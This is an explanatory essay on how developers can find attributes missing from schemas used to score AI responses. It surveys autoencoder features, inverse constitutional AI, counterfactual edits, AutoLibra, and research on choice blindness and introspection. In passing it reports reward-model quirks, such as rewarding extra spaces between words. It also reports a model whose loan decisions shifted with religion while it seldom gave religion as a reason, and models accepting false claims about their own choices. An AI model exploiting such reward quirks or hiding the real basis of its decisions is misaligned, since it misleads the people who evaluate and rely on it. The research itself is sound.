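Movva and colleagues analysed seven datasets: Arena, Community Alignment, HH-RLHF, PRISM, Reddit comments from SHP, PKU-SafeRLHF and the Tulu 3 mixture. They removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as maths and coding problems, so the results are weak evidence of how much people value correctness on such questions.

For five of the datasets, they compared three predictors of people's choices: one using only the 32 features, one using the full embeddings, and a reward model trained on the text. The table gives each predictor's AUC (chance is 0.5) and the features' gain over chance as a share of the reward model's.

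| Dataset | Features | Embeddings | Reward model | Features' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena | 0.700 | 0.712 | 0.716 | 93% |
| Community Alignment | 0.687 | 0.711 | 0.769 | 70% |
| HH-RLHF | 0.587 | 0.647 | 0.789 | 30% |
| PRISM | 0.671 | 0.674 | 0.722 | 77% |
| Reddit | 0.717 | 0.770 | 0.833 | 65% |
| Mean | 0.672 | 0.703 | 0.766 | 67% |

The 67% average is an explained share that uses the reward model to estimate the ceiling. Movva and colleagues also tried a larger reward model, but it was barely more accurate. If the embeddings are used as the ceiling instead, the features achieve 84% of the possible gain.

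On PRISM, the features predict preferences almost as well as the embeddings do, so the autoencoder discarded little information that mattered for prediction. On HH-RLHF, the embeddings achieve only about half of the reward model's gain. The rest of what the reward model learned from the text was hard to recover from the embeddings, so an autoencoder trained on them could not easily have captured it as features.

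The features seem to make sense to people. Three machine learning researchers from outside the team rated 47 features that predicted choices, and found all of them clear and 41 helpful. The features also often match the reasons annotators gave for their choices.

An attribute with a clear name can still mislead. On Community Alignment, responses that emphasise sustainability win 34 percentage points less often. Movva and colleagues read the examples and found that people had asked for help with something else, such as building a website, and one response had told them to consider the environmental impact of their web host. People probably cared about relevance, which depends on the prompt as well as the response. Hostility to environmentalism seems a less likely explanation, because most of the annotators describe themselves as being on the political left or in the centre. A developer who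 added "avoids sustainability" to a schema would penalise good answers about recycling.

### Measurable and expressed preferences

Movva and colleagues distinguish a dataset's measurable preferences, the qualities that differ between the responses in its pairs, from its expressed preferences, the qualities that predict which response people choose. They use an autoencoder to find the measurable preferences without using the choices, and a regression to identify which of them people express.

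Choices can't show whether people care about an attribute if the answers they choose between never differ in it. If the two answers in every pair are equally calm, then $z_j=0$ for calmness throughout the data, and $\beta_j z_j$ is zero whatever the value of $\beta_j$. The data therefore fit equally well whether people don't care about calmness or care about it more than anything else. Collecting more choices between the same answers doesn't help.

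Rare differences are almost as big a problem. Suppose calmness differs in only 100 of 10,000 pairs, and people choose the calmer answer in 60 of them. A split at least this uneven would happen by chance about 5% of the time, which is too weak as evidence when a developer is testing 32 features. The autoencoder might not even learn a feature for calmness, because rebuilding 1% of the pairs more accurately barely reduces its total error.

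The preferences a dataset can measure depend heavily on how its responses were generated. PRISM and Community Alignment gave annotators the same instruction, to start conversations about values. PRISM's responses came from 21 models and differ mainly in style, tone and whether the model engages with the question. Community Alignment asked one model for four responses that reflected different values, so its responses vary more in content, such as whether they offer practical steps or advice about mindset.

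A developer can therefore list the measurable preferences before paying anyone to judge the responses. If calmness isn't among them, the developer can generate answers that vary in calmness. It also helps to choose pairs carefully. *From Weights to Words*, which looks for named dimensions in choices between options, samples pairs at several levels of similarity so that the reasons it collects cover both small and large differences.

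Many attributes can be measured but have no clear relationship with people's preferences. Of the 22 named features on Arena, only seven had a statistically significant relationship with votes. *PReMISE* (2026), a method for building rubrics, drops any criterion that distinguishes between the responses in many pairs but doesn't favour the preferred one often enough. Length can be such a criterion, because responses often differ in length but the longer one may win only about half the time.

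But an average effect near zero doesn't prove that people are indifferent. Informal language makes a response more likely to win on Reddit and less likely to win on PRISM, so the two effects could cancel out if a developer combined the datasets. People within a dataset disagree too. On Community Alignment, most annotators prefer lists to paragraphs, but Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% prefer paragraphs. They find such disagreements by giving each annotator a separate coefficient and measuring how much the coefficients vary.

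Even a strong expressed preference may not belong in a schema. The largest effect on Arena is a dislike of refusals. Refusing lowers a response's chance of winning by 31 percentage points, often when the other response is toxic.

### Asking a language model for principles

A language model can also propose attributes directly. In constitutional AI, a model judges responses by a written list of principles, called a constitution. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, work backwards from people's choices to a constitution. They look for the short list of principles that best enables a language model to reproduce the choices, in five steps:

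1. A language model reads each pair, along with the person's choice, and proposes principles that would explain it, such as "select the more polite output".
2. A program groups principles with similar embeddings.
3. It keeps one principle from each group at random.
4. A language model applies each remaining principle to every pair and votes for one response or marks the principle as irrelevant.
5. The program discards principles that are relevant to fewer than 10% of pairs or that don't help to reproduce the choices, then keeps those with the most correct votes after subtracting the incorrect ones.

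The method needs very little data. In one test, Findeis and colleagues created 30 choices from three arbitrary rules, which favoured cats over dogs, green over blue and lemon ice cream over raspberry. The generated principles often closely matched the rules. In another, they reversed people's choices in AlpacaEval, a dataset of general requests. With a constitution based on 65 reversed choices, GPT-4o predicted 66% of new ones, compared with 27% without it.

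With the original choices, the constitution made little difference because GPT-4o already agreed with people most of the time. This is a problem when the method is used to look for omissions. A judge model that already favours calm answers may choose them whether or not its constitution mentions calmness, so adding calmness would barely change its overall accuracy. The votes on each principle are more informative. A principle that favoured numbered lists was right in 73% of the AlpacaEval pairs where it applied, but it applied in only 12% of pairs. A principle that applied slightly less often would have failed the 10% rule in the final step.

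Movva and colleagues compared the two methods on five datasets, using each method's top ten attributes per dataset. In separate regressions for each method, controlling for length, 43 of the autoencoder's 50 attributes were statistically significant, compared with 28 of the 50 principles. In a joint regression, the numbers fell to 34 and 21, so each method found something the other missed. The principles tended to be more general, such as answering the question directly, and did not capture Arena users' taste for formatting and dislike of refusals. On PKU-SafeRLHF, however, eight principles remained significant in the joint regression, compared with only four of the autoencoder's features.

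This is a reason to use several methods together. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2026) combines candidate attributes from four methods to predict judgments such as which papers a conference accepts and which stories readers vote for. One method uses a sparse autoencoder. Another repeatedly shows a language model the examples that the current criteria get wrong and asks it for new criteria, much as Agrawal and colleagues did by hand for the Moral Machine.

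### Does the attribute cause the preference?

Both methods find correlations. Movva and colleagues acknowledge that their features may not affect people's choices, but point out that a model trained on the data can learn them anyway. Findeis and colleagues also say that their method doesn't show causality, and that several constitutions may explain the same choices equally well.

Spangher and colleagues try to remove misleading candidates before measuring how well the rest predict preferences. They test whether a candidate reflects something outside the text, such as the time of day when someone posted it. They also check whether it is linked to other attributes. First-person language, for example, might predict votes only because it is common in a popular genre. A language model then checks whether the remaining candidates describe real qualities. These tests can remove only the sources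 of confusion that someone has already considered.

A more direct test is to change one attribute of a response, leave everything else alone and see whether the preference changes. Researchers call the edited version a counterfactual. Let $y_{A=1}$ be a version of a response with attribute $A$ and $y_{A=0}$ a version without it. In Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, the effect of $A$ on a reward model $r$ is the average difference

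$$R(A)=\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y_{A=1})-r(x,y_{A=0})\big].$$

Wang and colleagues look for attributes that a reward model favours but a stronger judge model disfavours. A language model proposes attributes from responses and their rewards. Another model edits responses to test each attribute, and the program generates variations on the most promising ones. Of the 17 final candidate attributes for Skywork-V2-8B, a leading reward model, ten passed a test on new prompts.

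One of the ten was putting three spaces between words. The search began with a candidate about spelling mistakes, because one of the sampled responses contained a typo. The reward model gave lower scores to responses with spelling mistakes and even lower scores to those with repeated words, but it gave higher scores to those with extra spaces. Someone who read only the original responses would probably not have suspected that extra spaces raised the score.

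*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests explanations of a reward model's preferences by editing both responses. If the model seems to have preferred a response because it gives clear steps, then adding clear steps to the other response should raise its reward, and removing them from the preferred one should lower it. GPT-4o's explanations passed both tests only 35% to 38% of the time, depending on the reward model. Explanations from smaller models trained using the results of such tests passed 38% to 48% of the time. Some failures may be due to clumsy edits, but many plausible-sounding explanations are probably wrong.

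*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) looks for attributes that affect language models' decisions about jobs, loans and university places. A language model proposes attributes after reading 30 applications, without seeing any decisions, and the researchers test each attribute on up to 2,500 applications. Almost none of the evidence for an attribute therefore comes from the applications that suggested it. The test edits the attribute in each application and compares how many decisions change in each direction. When an edit said that a loan applicant belonged to a minority religion, Claude Sonnet 4's approval rate rose by 3.7 percentage points, and the model seldom gave religion as a reason.

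These three methods show what affects a model's scores or decisions, which may not be what people value. Few people would choose an answer because it had three spaces between words. A counterfactual test of people's preferences needs people to judge the edited responses.

### When an edit changes too much

Even a careful edit changes more than one thing. When a model rewrites an answer to sound calmer, the answer may also become longer, vaguer or better written. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) changed the patient's gender in 919 medical questions, and a language model changed its answer to 14.9% of them. When they instead reworded one sentence without changing its meaning, the model changed its answer to 14.1%. The model may therefore have been sensitive to any change in wording, although the first result alone would have looked like evidence of gender bias.

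Yang and colleagues therefore recommend comparing each edit with a paraphrase that changes about as many words. When they reanalysed an earlier study of medical decisions this way, only 5 of 120 tests showed a significant effect. The same approach did show a clear gender bias when models guessed people's occupations from short biographies, so it can detect real effects.

Two other methods can reduce the problem. Wang and colleagues use three companies' editing models, which are unlikely to make all the same unintended changes. *RATE* (2024) edits each response twice, once to change the attribute and once to change it back, and compares the two edited versions. If the editing model always improves the grammar, both versions have the improvement.

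### Testing a particular schema

To find out what a schema leaves out, a developer has to test whether each candidate predicts anything that the listed attributes don't. The joint regression that Movva and colleagues used to compare two methods can do this if the listed attributes take the place of one method's attributes:

$$\Pr(A\text{ preferred})=\sigma\big(\alpha+w\cdot\Delta f_L+\beta_j\,\Delta z_j+\gamma\,\ell\big).$$

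Here $\Delta f_L$ contains the differences between the two responses' scores on the listed attributes, and $\Delta z_j$ is the difference in the candidate. If $\beta_j$ is clearly different from zero, the candidate predicts choices even when the responses have the same length and the same score on every listed attribute.

Fitting the schema first and then looking for candidates that correlate with its residuals can hide an omission. In the earlier example of clarity and calmness, regressing the residuals on calmness gives it a weight of only 0.18, because the weight on clarity has already absorbed most of its effect. A regression that includes both attributes gives calmness its full weight of 3. But because the two attributes nearly always change together, the developer needs about 17 times as many pairs to estimate that weight as precisely as if they were unrelated.

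Testing candidate attributes without including the listed ones can also miss attributes that matter. Suppose each point of clarity adds 2 to an answer's value and each point of calmness adds 1. Both have a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is −0.5. Calmness then has no correlation with value, because calmer answers tend to be less clear, and this loss cancels the gain from being calm. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) makes the general point that a true cause need not show up in raw correlations.

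A candidate's effect may also depend on the prompt. Jokes might help in casual conversations but do harm in medical answers, and so have no effect on average. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (Xu, Liu and Ai, 2026) adapts the autoencoder method to such cases. One version multiplies each feature by an indicator for the type of text, so that the feature's effect can change direction between types. In a simulation where every effect reversed between two periods, only this version recovered the effects. Another version compares texts only with others of the same type and gives rare types extra weight. It works better when the relevant type is rare but the effects have a consistent direction.

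A full test of a schema could go like this:

1. Divide the prompts into three groups, so that all the responses to a prompt are in the same group.
2. Use the first group to discover candidates, and to find the best weights and formula for the listed attributes.
3. Use the second group to test each candidate alongside the listed attributes, with a correction for the number of candidates.
4. Use the third group to compare the schema's predictions with and without the candidates that passed.

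The second step should come before new attributes are credited with better predictions. Otherwise, an attribute might seem useful only because it makes up for a bad formula. *Learning What Evaluators Value* (2026) largely does this by allowing any formula in which better scores on the criteria never lower the overall judgment. On its real datasets, any function of the scores would leave much of the variation in people's judgments unexplained, which suggests that better predictions may require more information.

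The correction in the third step matters because a search produces many candidates. If none of 32 candidates had a real effect, and the tests were independent, there would still be an 81% chance that at least one would pass at the usual 5% level. The Bonferroni correction divides that level by the number of candidates, which gives 0.16%. The count should include every candidate the developer tested on these data, even those dropped early. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* uses a less strict method that limits the expected proportion of false discoveries among the features it accepts. This method may be better when people will review the candidates anyway.

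Overall accuracy can hide an attribute that matters in only a few cases, as it did in the Moral Machine. The final comparison should therefore use the probabilities that the two models assign to people's actual choices. It should also look separately at the pairs whose options differ on the candidate attribute.

A candidate can pass all of these steps without being a missing attribute. Suppose people care only about clarity, but 30% of the variance in the verifier's clarity scores is random error. Suppose also that the candidate is short sentences, which have a correlation of 0.8 with true clarity. With every variable scaled to a standard deviation of 1, a linear regression gives the clarity score a weight of 0.55 and short sentences a weight of 0.43. Short sentences get this weight only because they help to measure clarity. New data from the same verifier would give the same result.

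Edited responses can help separate the two explanations. The developer could have a model rewrite medical answers to be calmer without changing their content, then ask people to choose between each new version and the original. The developer should also test some neutral paraphrases in the same way. If people chose the calmer versions 60% of the time but chose the paraphrases 58% of the time, most of the effect would come from the rewriting rather than the calmness.

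## What do people's own explanations reveal, and how far can they be trusted?

A developer can also ask people why they preferred one answer to another. A patient might write that an answer frightened her, which suggests calmness as an attribute without thousands of comparisons. Written reasons are easy to collect and already describe attributes in words. But people don't always know why they chose something, and some will sincerely explain a choice they never made.

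### From comments to missing attributes

Suppose a schema scores medical answers on correctness, clarity and brevity, and five patients comment on the answers they received about a lump in the neck. (The comments are invented.)

1. "It explained the scan well, but the first line scared me."
2. "Short, and right about the waiting time."
3. "Too long, and it never said who to call."
4. "I lay awake all night after reading it."
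5. "Good answer."

The developer first splits the comments into single points, because one comment can contain both praise and a complaint. The first three comments make two points each, the fourth makes one, and the fifth makes none because it gives only an overall verdict. The developer then links each point to the part of the answer it concerns and looks for a listed attribute that matches the point.

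| Point | What it refers to | Listed attribute |
|---|---|---|
| Explained the scan well | The paragraph on ultrasound | Clarity |
| First line scared me | An opening sentence about cancer | None |
| Short | The length of the answer | Brevity |
| Right about the waiting time | The sentence on appointments | Correctness |
| Too long | The length of the answer | Brevity |
| Never said who to call | No advice on what to do next | None |
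| Lay awake all night | An opening sentence about lymphoma | None |

Coverage is the share of points that match a listed attribute, which here is 4/7, or 57%. Of the three unmatched points, two are about alarm and one is about what to do next. Adding calmness to the schema would raise coverage to 6/7, or 86%. Without the middle column, the developer might have missed that the patient who lay awake and the one who was scared had the same complaint.

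Language models can sort these explanations into categories. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), 95 people explained why they preferred one AI adviser to another, and three language models independently assigned the explanations to 14 categories. The models were not shown which adviser each person had chosen, so the choice could not influence the sorting. Their agreement beyond chance was 0.96 out of 1 overall, but only 0.67 on comments about general quality. Two of the three were Claude models, which might make the same mistakes. The most common reason, given by 31 people, was that the adviser matched their own views. A developer might not want to add that to a schema, just as they might not want to add flattery.

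### AutoLibra

*AutoLibra* (Zhu, Cuvin and colleagues, 2025) automated the whole process for AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks such as finding a product on a website. It used one comment on each complete attempt at a task. For CoGym, where agents work alongside people, the comments came from users in 197 sessions. For the other tasks, five of the researchers wrote them, spending less than five minutes on each.

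In the first step, grounding, GPT-4o splits each comment into points and finds the behaviour each point refers to. For example, one user liked an agent's consistent holiday itinerary but complained that the agent froze at the end, which gives one positive point and one negative point. Most comments contain one or two points.

Another model, o3-mini, then clusters the points. It can group the complaint about freezing with praise for a quick reply, because both concern speed. Each group becomes a metric with a definition and examples of good and bad behaviour. Removing these examples reduced coverage by up to 30%. Zhu and colleagues also tried a standard statistical clustering method, but it mostly grouped points by task rather than by behaviour.

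To test the metrics, a judge model rates every attempt on each metric as good, bad or not applicable. GPT-4o then looks for a rating that matches each point in the person's comment. Coverage is the share of points with a match, and redundancy is the share of good or bad ratings that match no point. If the judge gave ten good or bad ratings to the five medical answers and four of those ratings matched the patients' points, redundancy would be 60%.

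AutoLibra's coverage is stricter than the simple count in the medical example because the judge must also agree with the person. If a user calls an agent slow and the judge rates its speed as good, the complaint counts as uncovered even though speed is on the list. Low coverage can therefore result from the judge's ratings as well as from gaps in the list.

As a list of metrics grows, it becomes more redundant, and its coverage eventually stops rising. Zhu and colleagues generated 20 sets of 4 to 13 metrics, kept those within one percentage point of the best coverage, and chose the least redundant. They then repeated the search with similar numbers of metrics until the results settled. Coverage levelled off at 6 to 10 metrics, depending on the dataset. The best coverage was 88% on WebArena and WebVoyager, which contain web tasks, and 60% on Sotopia, which contains social situations. Zhu and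 colleagues suggest that coverage was lower on Sotopia because its tasks are so varied.

Coverage was less than five points lower on comments that were not used to create the metrics, which suggests that the metrics are not just summaries of particular comments. But outside CoGym, the same five researchers wrote both sets of comments, so the result is weak evidence of what other people would mention.

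For each of five tasks, human reviewers checked 40 examples of every step except clustering. On average, they marked 95% of the grounding, 92% of the judge's ratings and 90% of the matches as fully correct. Errors at these rates could explain much of the missing 12% on the web tasks, but probably not all of the missing 40% on Sotopia. Checking the clustering would have meant sorting more than 400 points, so Zhu and colleagues treat good coverage as indirect evidence that the clusters make sense. This evidence is fairly weak, because a vague metric can match many different points.

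The comments revealed things that experts had overlooked. Sotopia's designers scored agents on seven dimensions, including whether they achieved their goals and were believable. AutoLibra added negotiation tactics and knowing when to end a conversation. The judge rated negotiation tactics as bad in 14% of attempts. On WebVoyager, AutoLibra added the quality of the final answer or summary, which was bad in 18% of attempts and did not match any of the experts' reasons for failure.

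AutoLibra also missed things the experts had included. It has no separate metrics for five of Sotopia's dimensions, although Zhu and colleagues still consider those dimensions valuable. Some of them overlap with AutoLibra's existing metrics, but others, such as following social rules, concern behaviour that rarely comes up. On WebVoyager, the experts blamed 25% of failures on agents misreading the screen. AutoLibra has no metric for this, and its annotators saw each attempt as text, without screenshots.

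A high redundancy score is therefore a poor reason to remove an attribute. Patients may never praise an answer for being safe to follow, because they take safety for granted, but they would object to an unsafe one. A developer who dropped safety because nobody mentioned it would leave out something patients care about.

Training results suggest that the metrics capture something useful. Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned a web agent on the attempts that scored highest on these metrics, and its success rate on WebVoyager rose from 34.8% to 39.7% over three rounds. There was no significant improvement when they chose attempts by asking a judge only whether the agent had achieved its goal.

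### Do reasons match real differences between responses?

Some public datasets contain written reasons. PRISM includes open comments on conversations, HelpSteer2-Preference includes annotators' justifications for their choices, and a subset of Community Alignment includes explanations of why annotators preferred a response. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which introduced Community Alignment, reports that the median annotator completed 26 conversations, compared with 6 in PRISM, and that at least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts. A developer can therefore look for reasons that one person gives repeatedly, or that several people give about the same prompt.

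Movva and colleagues used annotators' explanations in Community Alignment to check the features that their autoencoder had found without using those explanations. For each of 5,000 response pairs, a language model judged whether the annotator's explanation matched any of the roughly four active features, those on which the responses differed. It found a match for 60.4% of explanations, compared with 33.3% when the researchers substituted four random inactive features.

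The 33.3% baseline shows how easily a short explanation can match a broad feature by accident. If a third of the explanations without a genuine match still matched by accident, only about 41% of all explanations had a genuine match. Any coverage figure is easier to interpret with a baseline like this. For AutoLibra, a developer could get one by comparing each comment with the ratings of an unrelated attempt.

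The remaining explanations are a good place to look for missing attributes, although many may be too vague to match anything. The explanations that do match show that people often mention real differences between responses, but they don't show that those differences determined people's choices.

### People can be wrong about their reasons

Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgments, so they explain their choices by considering what would plausibly have caused them. In their view, these explanations are accurate only when the real cause is noticeable and plausible.

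In a well-known experiment, 52 passers-by in a shop judged the quality of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason. When the experimenters asked about it directly, nearly everyone denied it had made a difference.

No developer would want to add position to a schema, so this kind of mistake does little harm in a search for omissions. Another of their experiments is more worrying. Students watched an interview with a teacher who had a European accent. He was warm and enthusiastic in one version, and cold and intolerant in the other. Students who saw the cold version liked him less and mostly found his appearance, mannerisms and accent irritating, although these were essentially the same in both versions. They denied that disliking him had affected their view of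 these three things, and claimed that these things had made them like him less.

A patient could be wrong about why she dislikes a medical answer. If an alarming answer upsets her, she may sincerely complain that it is unclear. Her complaint would match a listed attribute, so coverage would rise even though the schema still omits calmness.

Not everyone accepts Nisbett and Wilson's conclusion. Nisbett and Wilson admit that they chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, though they add that their own predictions of what would influence people were no better. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics have misread the stocking experiment. It distinguishes a decision process from its psychological causes, and argues that only the process is a proper target of introspection. This may be a good defence of introspection, but a developer still needs to know which qualities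 of a response caused people to prefer it.

### Explaining a choice one never made

Researchers usually cannot tell whether an individual explanation is true, because nobody knows the real cause of the choice. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) elicited explanations that could not be entirely right. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. In some trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand people the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it.

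People noticed only 13% of the 354 swaps at the time, and no more than 26% including those they mentioned afterwards. The researchers call this choice blindness. Some people praised features that only the rejected face had, while others gave reasons that fitted only the face they had chosen. Independent raters found the explanations of swapped choices as detailed, emotional and confident as those of real ones.

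The wording of an explanation also reveals little about whether the person made the choice they are explaining. *How something can be said about telling more than we can know* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2006), from the same group, compared 163 explanations of swapped choices with 228 explanations of real ones, using word counts and a statistical analysis of meaning, and found very few differences. Choice blindness also occurs with things people can taste and smell. In *Magic at the Marketplace* (Hall et al., 2010), researchers secretly switched samples of jam and tea, and people noticed no more than a third of the switches.

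In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 people each choose the better response in 20 pairs from HH-RLHF, the kind of data that developers use to train reward models. In four of these trials, Wu showed them the response they had rejected on the next page as if they had chosen it, and asked them to justify it. They noticed only 18 of the 200 swaps, or 9%.

One participant compared two responses to a question about why people call Lucifer the morning star, and chose the one that explained the connection with Venus. After the swap, the page showed a response claiming that Lucifer is a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

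Most people did not simply justify whatever was on the screen. Wu used language models to sort the 200 explanations, with some manual checks:

| Explanation | Share |
|---|---|
| Noticed the swap | 9.0% |
| Fitted the response the person had chosen | 34.5% |
| Fitted the response on the screen | 21.0% |
| Too vague to tell | 35.5% |

When people missed the swap and gave a specific explanation, that explanation fitted their original choice 62% of the time. So most of these people had remembered something about the response they preferred.

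The swaps may have been unusually hard to notice because the page that asked for a reason showed only one response. Participants may also not have had strong preferences, since they agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time. If both responses stayed visible, participants would be less likely to explain the wrong choice by accident.

Explanations from language models have their own problems. Wu also had 15 models choose between responses, then told them they had chosen the other one. Nine accepted this in at most 1.5% of trials, but they could still see their original reasoning. When Wu had the models give only a choice at first, DeepSeek-R1 accepted the false claim 51.7% of the time, up from 1.5%. Six of the models still caught almost every false claim.

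### How well do people know their own weights?

More recent evidence gives more reason to trust introspection. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which people made 100 choices between homes to rent. A table described each home on nine attributes, such as size and kitchen quality. Afterwards, people reported how much they had cared about each attribute, and the researchers compared these reports with weights fitted to their choices.

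The average correlation between the weights people reported and the weights fitted to their choices was 0.80 in one study of homes and 0.86 in another. About half of the people choosing homes had relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report correctly, but the averages were still 0.75 and 0.82 when those people were excluded. Decision scientists who read a description of the studies of homes had predicted an average of 0.44. When people chose between real films, the average correlation was 0.57.

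Other people then looked at these choices and tried to work out the weights, with a bonus for accuracy. Their estimates correlated with the weights at about 0.63 on average for homes and 0.32 for films. People therefore seem to know something about their own choices that an observer can't infer from the choices alone.

Cash and Oppenheimer (2024), in *Parental rights or parental wrongs*, got less encouraging results when they had people choose between imaginary schools that differed in graduation rates, test scores and other attributes. Across four studies, the weights people reported and the weights fitted to their choices had average correlations of only 0.34 to 0.54. Weights fitted to 14 choices contain errors, so even perfect reports would not have given a correlation of 1. In a simulation of one study, perfect reports gave 0.79, compared with 0.52 for real people. These figures are not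 directly comparable with those of Morris and colleagues, because Cash and Oppenheimer calculated correlations across people for each attribute, while Morris and colleagues calculated them across attributes for each person. The reported weights would have led to a different choice of school in 16% to 21% of decisions.

Both studies presented the attributes in a table, so they show how well people can judge the importance of an attribute that someone has already named, but not whether people can name one themselves. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that people may be less aware of an attribute's influence when the attribute is less explicit, as calmness usually is in a page of text. But people can reveal a missing attribute without accurately judging its importance. A patient only has to mention that an answer frightened her, and the developer can estimate how much this matters from people's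 choices.

### Asking before people see the list

People's reasons are much less useful if they have already seen the list of attributes. According to Nisbett and Wilson, people explain a choice by looking for a plausible cause. The list supplies several, so a patient who has just rated an answer for correctness, clarity and brevity can explain almost any preference in those terms. Coverage will then be high whether or not the list is complete. This is a risk in datasets such as HelpSteer2 if the annotators who rate the named attributes also write the reasons.

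People readily accept suggested explanations for their reactions. Nisbett and Wilson had students read a passage from a novel in which a baby drowns, with or without a description of the baby's messy crib. The description made no detectable difference to the story's emotional impact. But when the experimenters pointed it out, 86% of those who had read it said it had increased the impact. Students who had read the story without the description predicted much the same effect. Many people can therefore give the same reason because it sounds plausible, even if it didn't affect their reactions.

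A suggestion can also hide the real cause. Nisbett and Wilson describe an older experiment in which people had to tie together two cords hanging too far apart to reach at once. The experimenter casually set one cord swinging, and most people soon realised they could use it as a pendulum. When he had first shown them a useless hint, twirling a weight on a cord, they all credited the twirling and denied that the swinging cord had helped.

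Open questions avoid such suggestions but miss more. In another of Nisbett and Wilson's experiments, students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon", which made them more likely to answer "Tide" when they later named a detergent. When asked an open question about why they gave such answers, almost none mentioned the word pairs, though nearly all remembered them. When asked directly about the pairs, about a third said the pairs had probably affected their answers. But for some answers, many more people reported an effect than the pairs could have influenced. So calmness may matter even if nobody mentions it in response to an open question, and many people agreeing that it matters when asked directly doesn't establish that it does.

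Open answers can also be hard to interpret. In *Let Me Clarify*, Holter, Sevastjanova and colleagues (2026) point out that people who praise an essay's originality might mean its ideas, its style or its structure. Their system, Attrify, asks follow-up questions when a description is ambiguous. They warn that too much guidance can steer people towards particular attributes, so a follow-up should ask what someone meant before offering options.

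Asking for the choice before the reason is also safer, because giving a reason can change the choice. *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026) tested this on three language models with questions about affordable housing. When the models had to explain first, between 21% and 35% of their choices differed from those they made without explaining. When they chose first and explained afterwards, two of the models changed less than 4% of their choices, but the third changed 21%. People may respond differently, but developers who use language models as judges should check for this effect.

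A sensible procedure is to have people choose a response, then explain the choice in their own words while both responses are still visible. They should see the schema only after that, and then say whether it leaves out anything they care about. Morris and colleagues used a similar order, asking for an open description before asking about particular attributes.

The developer can measure how much the list influences people by showing it to a random half of them before they explain their choices. Suppose 80% of the reasons this group gives match attributes on the list, but only 57% do in the group that hasn't seen it. The difference of 23 percentage points would then come from showing people the list, and the developer should look for missing attributes in the reasons given by the group that hadn't seen it.

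## Is a holistic judgment the right standard?

People's holistic judgments are sometimes wrong, but the methods described so far treat a gap between those judgments and the schema score as a possible fault in the schema. A patient may prefer an answer that confidently calls the lump in her neck harmless to one that tells her to see a doctor if it doesn't go away. If the second answer is better advice, a schema that lists correctness will rank it higher, and her preference will show up as a residual. A developer who reads many residuals like hers might decide that the schema should reward a confident tone.

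### When a formula beats the expert

Psychologists have long compared experts' predictions with those of simple formulas, and the formulas have usually been more accurate. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) summarises five studies in which people predicted something from a few facts, such as students' grades from their test scores and personality ratings. The table gives the average correlation between the predictions and the true values.

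| What people predicted | Judges | Model of each judge | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis, from a personality test | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Grades at Illinois, judged by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Grades at Illinois, judged by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Later faculty ratings of students at Oregon | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
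| Values that experimenters gave to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

The model of each judge, a linear regression that imitates the judge's own predictions, did better than the judges in all five studies. The exact weights mattered very little. Weights of random size did about as well as the model's, provided that each fact counted in the right direction, and equal weights did better still. These results count against the explanation that the model did better because it applied the judge's expertise more consistently.

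Dawes concludes that people are good at choosing what to look at but bad at combining the information. In one study he cites, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded several features of each and then rated the overall severity. The severity ratings did not predict how long patients survived, but a regression on the features the doctors recorded did.

This is bad news for anyone who treats an expert's overall verdict as the truth. It doesn't follow that her residuals are worthless, though. Let $R$ be the correlation between a judge's predictions and those of the model that imitates her. Let $m$ be the model's correlation with the outcome, and $e$ the correlation between her residuals and the outcome. Her own correlation with the outcome is then

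$$Rm+\sqrt{1-R^2}\;e .$$

Suppose $R=0.8$, $m=0.5$ and $e=0.15$. The judge scores $0.40+0.09=0.49$, slightly below the model's 0.50. But the best combination of the model and her residuals scores $\sqrt{0.5^2+0.15^2}\approx0.52$, higher than the judge or the model alone. Her residuals contain some real information along with a lot of noise, and she gives them too much weight.

The comparisons also have the condition that the experts and the formula use the same evidence. Dawes knew of no study in which experts did better when both used the same codable facts. Bishop and Trout, in *Epistemology and the Psychology of Human Judgment*, include this condition in what they call the golden rule of predictive modelling: formulas are at least as reliable as experts "when based on the same evidence". A schema that leaves something out does not meet the condition, because it has less evidence than a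 person who reads the whole response.

### Information the formula lacks

Paul Meehl, whose 1954 book started much of this research, gave the standard example of when an expert should overrule a formula. Suppose an equation uses facts such as a professor's age and introversion to estimate a 90% chance that he will go to the cinema tonight. If his doctor then reports that he has just broken his leg, any sensible person would abandon the equation, which leaves out broken legs because they are so rare.

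The danger is that people will too often think they have found a "broken leg", a special fact that justifies overriding the formula. Dawes makes this point about university admissions. A committee that admits someone with a low score because of a special talent must reject someone with a higher score, who might have an equally impressive talent that nobody looked for. Similarly, if a reader notices that one medical answer is unusually calm, somebody needs to score the other answers on calmness before the developer gives it credit.

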